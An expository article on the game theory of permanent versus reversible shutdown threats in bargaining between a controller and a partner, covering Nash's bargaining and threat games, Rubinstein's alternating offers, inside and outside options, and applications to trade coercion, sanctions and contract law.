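# Permanent and reversible shutdown threats in bargaining

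## Bargaining, credible threats and two kinds of switch

In bargaining, a shutdown threat is one party's threat to switch the other off unless it accepts the first party's terms. The party that holds the switch is the controller, and the other is the partner. A manufacturer makes such a threat when it warns a supplier that it will end their contract, and so does an employer who locks out workers until they sign. Economists and political scientists analyse these threats with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

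A permanent shutdown ends the relationship, and the controller can neither undo nor repeat it, but the controller can lift a suspension and impose it again later. Both usually hurt the controller too, since it loses whatever the partner was producing. That loss gives the partner a reason to doubt the threat, so the partner has to work out whether the controller would carry it out.

### The bargaining problem

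In 1950 the mathematician John Nash reduced negotiation to two objects, which Kıbrıs (2008) describes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The first is the set of feasible payoffs, which contains every combination of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome. The second is the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. Any one party can bring about disagreement by refusing, while an agreement needs everyone's consent. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union while it is joining. If the talks fail, the country keeps its old tariff and stays outside the Union, and the disagreement point is how much each side values that outcome.

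Nash's rule selects the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as with money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus, which is their total gain from agreeing. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: the parties leave no joint gain unused, parties in identical positions get identical payoffs, the units used to measure payoffs make no difference, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The disagreement point therefore strongly affects the outcome even when the parties reach an agreement, and a switch is a way to move that point.

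Suppose a relationship yields 100 a period, and the old terms, those in force before the dispute, give each party 50. While the partner is switched off, the controller earns 30 a period from a replacement and the partner earns nothing. The surplus from keeping the relationship going is therefore 70 a period.

| State of the relationship | Controller, per period | Partner, per period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
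| Old terms | 50 | 50 | Until the parties change them |
| Permanent shutdown | 30 | 0 | For ever |
| Suspension | 30 | 0 | Until the controller lifts it |

To compare a permanent loss with a loss that lasts one period, we need a discount factor, δ, which is the weight a party gives to a payoff one period later. It lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and the same payment in ten periods is worth about 35. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 in this case. Permanent shutdown thus reduces the controller's payoff from 500 to 300 and the partner's from 500 to 0, while in a one-period suspension the controller loses 20 and the partner loses 50. Both losses are ten times as large when the shutdown is permanent, so their ratio is the same.

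### When a threat is credible

The partner stands to lose more than the controller, but that does not mean the partner should give in. The economist Reinhard Selten explained why in 1965 with a small game, which *Game Theory* (Slantchev, 2008) uses to introduce the subject. Player 1 can stop at once, and each player then gets 2. If he goes on, player 2 chooses between giving him 3 and herself 1, and giving both of them 0. She wants him to stop, so she threatens to give both of them 0 if he goes on.

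If player 1 believes her threat, he stops, and neither player could do better by changing plans alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But the threat works only as long as player 1 never tests it. If he went on, player 2 would be choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0, and she would take the 1.

Backward induction exposes the bluff by working from the last decision in the game back to the first. At each decision, one finds what the party making it would do and replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs. In Selten's game, player 2 would take her payoff of 1, so player 1 goes on and gets 3. The corresponding solution concept is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party would depart at any point in the game, including points that the parties never reach. A threat is credible if its maker would want to carry it out when the time came,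 and subgame perfection rules out equilibria that rest on threats that are not credible.

The controller demands 70 of the 100 and threatens a permanent shutdown if the partner refuses. After a refusal, it can shut down and earn 30 a period, or continue under the old terms and earn 50. It would continue, so a partner that foresees this refuses. (There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the partner gives in, because a share of 30 is better than nothing, but it depends on a shutdown that the controller would not want to carry out.) The controller's choice depends on its replacement value, the amount it earns per period without the partner, and not on the partner's loss. If the replacement value were 60, the controller would prefer the shutdown to the old terms, and its threat would be credible.

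### Rubinstein's alternating offers

This result depends heavily on a very special procedure, in which one party makes a single demand and the other gives a single answer. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, consider several alternatives. If one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a refusal leaves both with nothing, the proposer takes everything, since the other party would accept any amount, however small. In experiments, however, many outcomes lie near an equal split or a split of two thirds to one third. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this difference to the model's payoffs, which leave out a taste for fairness and the wish to reject an insulting offer. If the parties have a fixed number of rounds and do not mind waiting, whoever makes the last offer before the deadline gets everything.

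In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns proposing a division, with no deadline. Party A proposes first. Party B either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later, which A may then accept or refuse. Neither party receives anything until they agree, and the only disadvantage of refusing is the delay.

Nash equilibrium does not help here because it allows any division. Slantchev shows that A can demand any share and threaten to refuse every other offer forever, and B's best reply is to accept. But this threat is not credible, because A would do better to take any positive offer than to keep refusing forever.

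Subgame perfection gives a precise answer. Let the pie be 1 and let both parties have the same discount factor. The game looks the same every time a party makes a proposal, so it is reasonable to look for an equilibrium in which the proposer always claims the same share, x, and the other party always accepts. A responder who refuses today can claim x tomorrow, and that prospect is worth δx today. The proposer must leave the responder at least that much and has no reason to leave more:

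1 − x = δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder gets the rest, δ/(1 + δ). Out of 100, the first proposer receives 66.7 when δ is 0.5, 52.6 when it is 0.9 and 50.25 when it is 0.99. As the parties become more patient, the first proposer's share approaches one half, because the advantage of proposing first comes only from the loss caused by one period's delay.

The result does not depend on the derivation's assumption that the parties make the same claims every time. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which is simple when both parties have the same discount factor δ. Let M be the largest share that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth at least δm and at most δM to it. It will accept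 anything above δM, so the proposer can secure 1 − δM, and therefore m ≥ 1 − δM. It will never accept less than δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

Bargaining power in this model comes from patience. When the discount factors differ, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own factor and δ₂ the other party's. A proposer with 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 gets about 71 per cent, and if they swap discount factors it gets about 36 per cent. But Binmore and his co-authors point out that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is again a possible equilibrium outcome. They say the importance of this depends on whether time or money is more finely divided in the situation at hand, and judge that money usually is.

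### What happens while the parties argue

Rubinstein's bargainers earn nothing during the dispute. That suits two people arguing over a pie, but in a continuing relationship the modeller has to decide what each party receives until they agree, and models differ on this. In *Repeated bargaining*, a new pie arrives every period, and any pie that arrives during a dispute disappears because production has stopped. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) objected that earlier models treated every labour dispute as a strike of this kind. They observed that in the United States, workers often keep working at the old contract's pay while negotiations continue after it expires, an arrangement they call a holdout.

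The result depends on what the parties earn while they disagree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies bargaining over a surplus that arrives every period. If production stops and both parties earn nothing until they agree, Rubinstein's split is an equilibrium of this model, and the first proposer gets 100/(1 + δ) of each period's 100. If the old terms continue instead, each party can secure 50 a period by refusing any new agreement. Neither can then get more than 50, because there is only 100 to share.

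For patient parties these answers are almost the same, but only because the old terms were equal. If the old terms had given the controller 70 and the partner 30, a stoppage that left both with nothing would have moved the division towards 50 each, while a dispute during which the old terms still applied would have left it at 70 and 30, however long it lasted. A suspension fits neither assumption, because the controller draws 30 from its replacement while the partner draws nothing, so the even split no longer follows.

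Somebody usually chooses what happens during a dispute, and Busch and Wen model this by having the parties play a small game after every refusal. In their leading example, the surplus is 1 a period and each party can cooperate or not. Both get 0.4 if they cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 0.2 and the other gets 0.6. In one equilibrium, neither party ever cooperates during a dispute, and they get Rubinstein's shares. In another, player 1 cooperates alone whenever player 2 has refused an offer, and player 2 compensates player 1 for the loss of 0.2 in its next proposal. Player 2 therefore gains a net 0.4 from such a refusal and can demand more. Player 1's opening share falls from 1/(1 + δ) to 0.6/(1 + δ), which for very patient parties means from about a half to about three tenths.

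Other equilibria of this model involve delay, even though both parties know everything and reason perfectly. When Busch and Wen change the payoffs for lone cooperation so that one party loses 1.1 and the other gains 0.9, the gain is too small to compensate for the loss, and Rubinstein's split is the only equilibrium outcome. Still, a controller with a switch can choose what the other party earns during a dispute, so one cannot assume that the outcome is unique.

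### Irreversible acts and irrevocable commitments

The permanence of a shutdown is different from the firmness of the threat to carry it out, though the two are easy to confuse. An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards, while a commitment is irrevocable if its maker cannot back out beforehand. Binmore and his co-authors define a commitment as an action that limits an agent's later choices in a way "beyond his power to revise". A binding commitment to a threat is an arrangement that forces its maker to carry the threat out, whether or not it then wants to.

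The controller that demands 70 and announces a permanent shutdown is threatening an irreversible act, but it has not irrevocably committed to carrying it out. It can change its mind until it throws the switch, and 50 a period is a good reason to do so. Irreversibility even makes the threat less credible here, because the partner can calculate that, with δ at 0.9, the controller would lose 200 from a permanent shutdown, compared with 20 from a one-period suspension.

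A commitment can also be irrevocable when the threatened act is reversible. For example, a controller could give an outside agent the switch and orders to suspend the partner for one period after any refusal, with no way for the controller to countermand them. The act is reversible because the partner comes back after the suspension, but the controller cannot prevent it. If the orders were to shut the partner down permanently, the act would be irreversible and the commitment irrevocable. If the controller only warns of a suspension and remains free not to carry it out, the act is reversible and the commitment revocable.

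Part of the confusion comes from cases where an irreversible act creates the commitment. Slantchev's example is an army that holds a city with a river behind it and one bridge for retreat. If the enemy attacks, the defenders would rather retreat (payoff 0) than fight (−1), so their threat to fight is not credible and the enemy attacks. But if they burn the bridge beforehand, in plain view of the enemy, they have to fight any attack. The enemy would then get −1 from attacking and 0 from staying away, so it stays away. The defenders keep the city without a battle, for a payoff of 1, which is more than they could get with the option to retreat.

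A permanent shutdown resembles burning the bridge only in that nobody can undo it. The army burns its bridge before the enemy decides, which changes what the enemy expects, but the controller throws its switch after the partner has refused, when the threat has already failed. To imitate the army, the controller would have to remove its own option of keeping a stubborn partner on before the partner decides. The economist Thomas Schelling gave many examples of how hard it is to bind oneself in this way, which is why Binmore and colleagues use subgame perfection as the standard for ordinary bargaining. They add that if a party really can bind itself, its threats will be overwhelmingly important.

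## How the partner's value offsets a binding threat

If the controller has bound itself to carry out the threat, the partner can no longer treat it as a bluff. The controller still cannot demand whatever terms it likes, because the partner has leverage from what the controller would lose in a shutdown.

### Nash's game of threats

Nash's 1950 theory fixed the disagreement point before bargaining began. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties determine it by making threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007) present his game in two stages in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*.

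In the first stage, each party independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree. The payoffs the parties would receive if both threats were carried out form the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties use Nash's bargaining rule to divide the gains from agreeing, measured from that point. The threats are binding, but in the theory the parties always agree, so nobody has to carry one out.

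Nash also gave a reason to expect his rule in the second stage. Suppose each party names the payoff it wants. If the two demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for, and if not, they carry out their threats. Many divisions are equilibria, because once the demands exactly use up the pie, neither party can ask for more without losing the agreement. Nash then made it slightly uncertain which demands were compatible. As that uncertainty shrank to zero, only the division given by his rule remained an equilibrium.

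When the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, the result is a short formula. Let S be the most they can earn together, which is 100 a period in the running example, and let dC and dP be what the controller and the partner would get without an agreement. Agreeing adds S − dC − dP, and each party receives half of that on top of its disagreement payoff. The controller's share is therefore

dC + (S − dC − dP)/2 = (S + dC − dP)/2,

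and the partner gets the rest, (S − dC + dP)/2. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, point out. Since S is fixed, whatever one party gains from the threats the other loses, so the controller looks for a threat that makes dC − dP as large as possible and the partner for one that makes it as small as possible.

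Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. In the top row, players 1 and 2 get 1 and 5 in one column, and 2 and 4 in the other. In the bottom row, both get 0. Without binding threats, player 1 would never choose the bottom row, so player 2 picks the column that gives it 5, and player 1 gets 1. In Nash's game, player 1 threatens to choose the bottom row. Player 1's payoff minus player 2's is 0 there, compared with −4 or −2 in the top row, so they split their maximum total of 6 equally.

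The two economists then make carrying out the threat worse for player 1, who now gets −1 in the bottom row if player 2 chooses the first column. Player 2 can hold the difference at −1 by choosing that column, so the shares become 2.5 for player 1 and 3.5 for player 2. Lowering the threatener's payoff by 1 has reduced its share by 0.5.

### The running example

A binding threat of permanent shutdown makes the disagreement point 30 for the controller and 0 for the partner. The controller's share is (100 + 30 − 0)/2, or 65, and the partner's is 35. Without a commitment, the partner could ignore the same threat and keep its 50.

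The controller's gain of 15 is half the difference between what the two sides would lose in a shutdown. Compared with the old terms, the partner would lose 50 a period and the controller 20. For any old terms that share out the full 100, a binding threat changes its maker's share by the target's loss minus the maker's loss, divided by two. If the old terms had given the controller 70 and the partner 30, the controller would have lost 40 in a shutdown and the partner only 30. The formula would still give the controller 65, so the threat would have lowered its share by 5.

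The length of the stoppage matters more than whether it can be reversed. With δ at 0.9, a binding threat of permanent shutdown is worth 150 in total to the controller. A binding threat to suspend the partner for one period, after which the old terms resume, is worth half of 50 − 20, or 15. If the suspension would instead last until the partner signed, never signing would give both parties the same payoffs as a permanent shutdown, so the controller would again get 65 a period.

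Lloyd Shapley's original method for valuing threats, which Kohlberg and Neyman compare with Nash's, shows why the formula has to include the harm a threat would do to its maker. Shapley's method uses the amount each party could guarantee itself. Suppose the controller alone decides whether work continues. It can guarantee itself 50 by leaving the old terms in place, while the partner can guarantee itself nothing, since the controller might shut it down. The method then gives the controller (100 + 50 − 0)/2, or 75. This calculation combines the controller's 50 from continuing with the partner's 0 from a shutdown, although the two can never happen together. The result would still be 75 however much a shutdown hurt the controller.

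### Where the partner's leverage comes from

The partner can have leverage because it is hard to replace, has other customers, or could cause damage by leaving. In the table, the parties start from the old terms of 50 each, and the controller makes a binding threat of shutdown.

| Situation | Controller without agreement | Partner without agreement | Controller's share | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
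| Replacement worth 30 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| No replacement | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Shutdown damages the controller | −20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Partner can earn 40 elsewhere | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |

If the controller cannot replace the partner at all, each of them loses 50 in a shutdown, and the controller gains nothing from the threat. Being hard to replace can reduce the controller's disagreement payoff to zero but no lower, so it cannot get a partner with no outside option more than half.

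The damage from a supplier's departure has no such limit. It might stop a production line that makes other goods, leaving the controller worse off than if it had never dealt with the supplier. If the controller's disagreement payoff is −20, it ends up with 40, which is less than it would have had if it had said nothing and stayed on the old terms.

Other customers help the partner even when the controller could easily replace it. A partner that can earn 40 a period elsewhere while switched off loses only 10, and the controller loses 20, so the threat lowers the controller's share to 45. (This assumes that the partner can earn the 40 while the dispute goes on. If it has to leave for good to get it, the 40 is an outside option, which affects bargaining differently.)

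In the last two cases, the controller can protect itself by making no threat, but only if the partner cannot stop work on its own. Both parties choose threats in Nash's game, so if the partner's departure would leave the controller with −20, the partner would want to commit to leaving unless it got better terms. The controller would then end up with 40 even if it had never threatened a shutdown.

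The law can also punish a party for carrying out a threat. *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier working paper by Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), applies an extension of Nash's solution to a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The power to refuse is worth about a quarter of their total output to the regulator, in bribes or other favours. If an unjustified refusal carries an expected punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − c)². A punishment worth half the lost output would therefore reduce it from 25 per cent of total output to about 6.

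Both sides have reason to spend money on improving their disagreement payoffs. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos) studies costly, irreversible investments that may improve a party's threat payoff but leave less to share. Suppose the controller pays 5 a period to keep a second supplier ready, which raises its replacement value from 30 to 50. The total falls to 95, and the controller's disagreement payoff, after the expense, rises to 45. The controller now gets 70, which is 5 more than before, and the partner gets 25, which is 10 less. The second supplier may never deliver anything. In this calculation, the controller gains from such spending if it raises the replacement value by more than twice what it costs.

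### Third parties and stockpiles

Replacements and other customers are usually third parties, whose behavior in a dispute is hard to predict. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, uses Nash's rule to model a country that threatens a trade crisis to extract a concession from a rival. The concession is half the difference between the defending country's loss and the coercing country's loss, both measured as political pressure on the government.

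To estimate the defender's loss, Kranz starts with the goods it normally uses, weighted by how much trouble a shortage of each would cause. He subtracts the imports that would still arrive in a crisis and domestic output, including exports the defender could quickly redirect to its own market. Lost export sales add to the defender's loss. The coercer's loss consists of the goods it could neither buy from the defender nor replace, plus its lost sales to the defender.

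Suppose a country uses 100 units of a good. It makes 40, buys 20 from third countries and buys 40 from its rival. If the rival cuts it off, the country is 40 units short. If the lost sales would put 20 units of pressure on the rival, the rival can extract a concession worth (40 − 20)/2, or 10. If third countries could send another 20 units, the shortage would fall to 20, equal to the pressure on the rival, and the concession would be zero. In Kranz's model, the rival would then not start the dispute.

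A norm against giving in to coercion can have the same effect. Kranz represents it as a share of normal supply that a country can lose before any political pressure arises. With a share of one fifth, the country in the example would feel a shortage of 40 as if it were 20, and again the rival could extract nothing. In the model, imports from the rival can also make a country more secure, because the rival would lose those sales in a crisis. Because of this mutual dependence, a country that stops buying from a rival gives up some of its leverage over that rival.

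Third parties can also take sides, and may want payment for it. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model sanctions with three players: a country imposing them, a target, and a large bystander that can join either side or act alone. They calibrate the model to Russia's crude oil trade in 2021, before the extensive sanctions, and treat India and China together as the bystander.

| What India and China do | Reduction in Russia's welfare |
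|---|---|
| Join the sanctioning countries | At most 2.15% |
| Act alone | At most 1.45% |
| Cooperate with Russia | 0.87% |

Cooperation with Russia best matches the observed changes in trade flows and in the discount on Russian oil. Morgan and Xia conclude from the last two rows that the sanctions could have been roughly 70 per cent more effective if India and China had acted alone, or if the sanctioning countries had made them a better offer.

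A target can still have to pay a lot for a bystander's help. When both sides bid for the bystander's support in the calibrated model, the sanctioning countries bid enough to make Russia pay more, but never enough to win. Russia's payment to the bystander then causes part of the loss that the sanctions are meant to cause. In the running example, a partner whose other customers normally pay 40 might get only 25 from them once they know that the controller has switched it off. The controller's share would then be 52.5 instead of 45, and its threat would again be worth making.

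Morgan and Xia also find that sanctions need not hurt the country that imposes them. A tariff can push down the price the target receives, and if India and China act alone, the sanctioning countries' own welfare rises until Russia's loss reaches 0.65 per cent. All these figures come from a deliberately simple model of one market. They estimate the losses that would enter Nash's formula and do not show whether Russia would make a concession.

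Stockpiles also reduce losses, but only until they run out. Kranz briefly mentions emergency inventories as one way to make domestic supply more secure. Suppose the controller has a stock that covers its loss of 20 a period for three periods, and ignore the cost of holding and refilling it. The controller's gain from a binding threat of a one-period suspension rises from 15 to 25, because it would lose nothing during the suspension. Its gain from a binding threat of permanent shutdown rises proportionally much less, from 150 to about 177, so stocks matter most when the stoppage would be short. If the partner had the stock instead, the partner's loss would fall and so would the controller's gain.

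### Must a threat hurt its target more than its maker?

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that, contrary to what many people believe, a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the party making it more than the target. The example is a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States blockades the island and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. If the Soviet Union stays away, the United States gets 2 and the Soviet Union gets −2. If it runs the blockade, the United States can give way or fight. Giving way yields −15 for the United States and 5 for the Soviet Union, while fighting yields −10 and −5.

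The United States would lose twice as much from war as the Soviet Union would. It would still fight, because −10 is better for it than −15. The Soviet Union stays away because −2 is better for it than −5. Each side compares the payoffs from its own choices and has no reason to compare its losses with the other side's.

This is consistent with Nash's formula, which concerns the size of the gain. If war were the disagreement point in Slantchev's example and the two sides could negotiate and pay each other, their combined payoff would be at most 0. The American share would then be (0 − 10 + 5)/2, or −2.5, and the Soviet share 2.5. The United States does better in Slantchev's game because the Soviet Union can only comply or refuse. In a negotiation, the Soviet Union could ask for compensation for sparing the United States such a damaging war.

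The same is true of a shutdown that would leave the controller with −20 and the partner with nothing. If the controller could bind itself to a demand for 60 as well as to the threat, the partner would have to choose between 40 and 0. It would accept 40, even though the controller would lose 70 in a shutdown and the partner only 50. If the controller binds itself only to the threat and the parties then bargain over the terms by Nash's rule, the controller gets 40, less than the 50 it had under the old terms. Under that rule, a binding threat improves on the controller's old terms only when the partner would lose more than the controller in a shutdown.

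### Who enforces the threat?

The main objection to Nash's solution is that it assumes the threat will be enforced, although the controller would rather go back to the old terms than carry out the shutdown. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that equilibrium analysis would disregard such a threat, but they argue that parties seeking a cooperative settlement cannot ignore it. They also suggest reading the solution as what an arbitrator might decide. This is reasonable, but it is little help to a controller that has no arbitrator and whose partner thinks it is bluffing. Such a controller would need a way to bind itself, or a threat that works without commitment.

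Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, reply that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. In their 2007 model of this setting, each party chooses an action and a demand in every round, and both earn whatever their actions yield until one accepts the other's demand. An enforceable contract fixes their payoffs from then on. If both parties are certain to be fully rational, a wide range of divisions is possible. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small chance that either party is a stubborn type that follows a set bargaining plan, which a rational party can imitate.

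As that chance shrinks towards zero, each party can guarantee itself almost exactly its share from Nash's threat game by demanding that share in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its Nash threat while it waits for the other side to give in.

The running example gives some idea of why this works. The controller demands 65 and keeps the partner suspended in the meantime. By holding out, the partner gives up the 35 a period it could have by accepting. Suppose the partner demands 50. By holding out, the controller gives up only 20 a period, since it could have 50 by accepting and is earning 30. Each would get 15 a period more if the other gave in than if it accepted the other's terms, but the partner loses more by waiting, so its position is weaker. The same is true for any demand by the partner above 35, which is what the controller has offered.

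In this model, the controller carries out its threat during the talks, so no one has to force it to do so after they fail. The parties still need a court or some other authority to enforce their contract. The argument suits a suspension much better than a permanent shutdown, because a controller can maintain a suspension while it waits for an answer. A permanent shutdown would end the bargaining, so a controller that threatens one still needs the commitment that Nash assumed.

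## Ending the relationship by choice, by chance or for a time

In Nash's threat game, the controller gets a share of 65 if a shutdown would leave it with 30 a period, however the shutdown comes about. When neither party can bind itself, the same 30 may raise the controller's share by 15 or not at all, depending on whether the controller has to leave for good to get the 30.

Suppose production stops when a dispute begins and resumes when the parties agree. They take turns making offers, and both are very patient. If neither had any other income, they would split the 100 evenly, as in Rubinstein's model. The table shows what the controller gets if it also has a replacement for the partner. The partner gets the rest.

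| How the controller comes to earn its replacement value | Controller's share if the replacement is worth 30 | Controller's share if the replacement is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses to end the relationship for good | 50 | 60 |
| It uses the replacement until the parties agree | 65 | 80 |
| Chance ends the relationship for good | 65 | 80 |

### Leaving by choice

*Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) describes an academic economist who is negotiating her pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. She will not work for less than the rival offer, but it is not obvious whether her pay will equal or exceed it. The rival offer is an outside option because she can take it only by ending the negotiations, and she alone decides whether to do so.

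A controller that can end the relationship and earn 30 a period from a replacement is in the same position. Assume that it can leave only after refusing an offer, so that the partner always has a chance to propose something acceptable first. With δ at 0.9 and no exit, whoever proposes gets 52.6 a period and the other party gets 47.4. If the partner offers the controller 47.4, the controller can accept, refuse and get 52.6 from the next period on, which is worth 47.4 today, or leave and get 30. Leaving is the worst of these, so the partner has no reason to raise its offer. The option to leave therefore doesn't change the split, and the controller's share still approaches 50 as the parties become more patient.

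If the replacement is worth 60, the controller would rather leave than accept 47.4, so the partner has to offer 60, but no more. When the controller proposes, the partner can refuse and get 40 from the next period on, which is worth 36 today, so the controller claims 64. As δ approaches 1, that 36 approaches 40, and the controller gets 60 whoever proposes.

Under the outside option principle, an outside option has no effect if it is worth less than its holder would get by bargaining without it. If it is worth more, the holder gets the value of the option and the other party gets the rest. Binmore and colleagues add in their 1989 survey that the parties reach no agreement when both could do better by leaving than by bargaining.

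An outside option thus sets a floor under its holder's share, and a floor of 30 matters only to a controller that would otherwise get less, as an impatient one might. In the survey's version of Rubinstein's model, when offers follow each other quickly, the parties' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A controller that discounts the future three times as fast as its partner would therefore get only 25, and an exit worth 30 would raise its share to 30.

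The same is true of the partner's exit. In Nash's threat game, the controller's share falls from 65 to 45 if the partner can earn 40 elsewhere while switched off. If each side has to leave for good to earn its outside income, 40 for the partner and 30 for the controller, neither gains by leaving and they split the 100 evenly.

### Earning during a stoppage

*On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) uses the sale of a house to distinguish inside options from outside options. An inside option is a payoff that a party can enjoy while it goes on bargaining, such as the seller's enjoyment of living in the house while she negotiates with a buyer. An offer from a second buyer is an outside option, because she cannot collect the money without giving up on the first buyer.

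A controller that earns 30 from a replacement during a temporary stoppage has an inside option. Let x be the controller's share when it proposes and y its share when the partner proposes. If the controller refuses an offer, it earns 30 for one period and then gets x. If the partner refuses, it earns nothing for one period and then gets 100 − y. Each proposer offers the other party just enough to accept:

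y = (1 − δ)30 + δx, and 100 − x = δ(100 − y).

The solution is x = (100 + 30δ)/(1 + δ) and y = (30 + 100δ)/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the controller gets 66.8 when it proposes and 63.2 when the partner proposes. Both numbers approach 65 as δ approaches 1. Replacing the 30 with 60 gives 81.1 and 78.9 at the same δ, and both approach 80 as δ approaches 1.

The controller does better because it loses less by waiting. At an even split, it would lose only 20 in each period of delay, while the partner would lose 50, so it could hold out for more. When the controller gets 65 and the partner 35, each loses 35 per period of delay. A controller that can only leave for good lacks this advantage because it earns nothing during the talks. At an even split, both parties then lose 50 per period, however good the replacement would be afterwards.

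An injunction, a court order forbidding some activity, is the standard legal example. Suppose a factory would earn 100 a week by working at night, and a neighbour who values her quiet at 30 a week has an injunction against it. She has quiet during the talks and can still sell her consent when they end. Lifting the injunction would create a surplus of 70 a week, so the factory would pay her 30 plus half of that, or 65 a week. Wickelgren notes that this works only if the factory could still benefit from night work later. If the injunction permanently drove its customers to other suppliers, the factory would have no reason to pay for her consent.

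A dispute can also involve both inside and outside options. Suppose the controller earns 30 during the stoppage, and the partner could get 40 by leaving for good. If the partner could not leave, they would agree on 65 for the controller and 35 for the partner. The partner would rather leave than take 35, so the controller has to give it 40 and keeps 60. The general procedure is to apply Nash's rule to what the parties earn while bargaining, then raise the share of anyone who would prefer to leave.

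All this assumes that the stoppage starts automatically when the parties fail to agree, as a strike might, or that an injunction is already in force. If a controller instead chooses each period whether to suspend the partner, it must also want to do so when the time comes for the threat to work.

### Losing the relationship by chance

A relationship can also end without either party choosing it. The partner might go bankrupt during a long dispute, or a regulator might cancel the contract. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two models of alternating offers, one in which the parties want to settle because they are impatient and one in which they fear that the negotiations will break down. Each model has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very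 small.

In the second model, suppose the parties do not mind waiting, but each refusal has a probability p of ending the relationship for good, leaving the controller with 30 and the partner with nothing. If the controller refuses an offer, it gets 30 with probability p and otherwise makes the next proposal. The equations are the same as for a stoppage, with 1 − p in place of δ. With a 10 per cent risk of breakdown, the controller gets 66.8 when it proposes and 63.2 when it responds. Its share approaches 65 as the risk shrinks.

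The controller would never choose this shutdown, since it prefers 50 to 30. But its reluctance does not help the partner, because the controller does not decide whether the breakdown happens. Each refusal exposes both parties to the risk, and at an even split the partner has 50 to lose and the controller only 20. The controller can therefore afford to refuse more often. (The same logic makes it tempting to create a risk of shutdown deliberately.)

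In the 1989 survey, one rule covers all the cases in the table: the disagreement point is what the parties would get if they refused each other's offers for ever. During a stoppage, the controller would earn 30 a period and the partner nothing. If breakdown were possible, it would eventually happen and give them the same payoffs. If the controller could get the 30 only by leaving, endless refusal would give both parties nothing, and the 30 would only set a minimum for the controller's share. According to the survey, economists modelling wage negotiations commonly use the exit payoffs as the disagreement point. In the running example, that mistake would give the controller 65 instead of 50.

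When the parties are impatient and also fear a breakdown, the result lies in between. Suppose production has stopped, both parties discount the future at the rate ρ, and breakdowns occur at the rate λ. The controller would have to wait for a breakdown before earning its 30, so its disagreement payoff, the value of refusing forever, is only 30λ/(λ + ρ) a period. If the two rates are equal, this payoff is 15 and the controller's share is (100 + 15)/2, or 57.5. If breakdowns occur at nine times the discount rate, the payoff is 27 and the share is 63.5. The share approaches 65 as breakdowns become more frequent relative to the discount rate.

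### A duty that can be performed only once

Wickelgren applied the principle to a 1999 article by the law professors Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison, who had argued that people can extract money from the other side by using a court order they do not really want. One of their examples simplifies *Peevyhouse*, a 1962 Oklahoma case. A miner has promised to put the topsoil back on a farmer's land, which would cost the miner $30,000. The farmer values the work at $8,000, though leaving the soil off would reduce the land's market value by $10,000. If the court orders the miner to do the work, he has good reason to pay the farmer to release him from it.

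Ayres and Madison used Nash's formula. Cancelling the work would save 22,000 dollars overall, so the farmer should get his 8,000 plus half the saving, or 19,000. This is much more than the 10,000 he would get in damages, so he appears to have a reason to ask for work that costs far more than it is worth.

But once the miner has put the soil back, there is nothing left to bargain over, so enforcing the order is an outside option. The miner can offer 8,000 and never raise it, because the farmer can do no better by enforcing the order, and delay costs the miner nothing while he is neither paying the farmer nor moving soil. The farmer gets 8,000 and would have done better to ask for damages. Wickelgren argues that a farmer who insists on having the work done most likely values it at more than 10,000.

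The farmer's share is smaller than the even split in the running example because the two disputes hurt the parties differently. In the running example, a production stoppage hurts both the controller and the partner, so the controller can get half of the total without any exit. The miner loses nothing by waiting, so the farmer would get nothing without the threat of enforcement.

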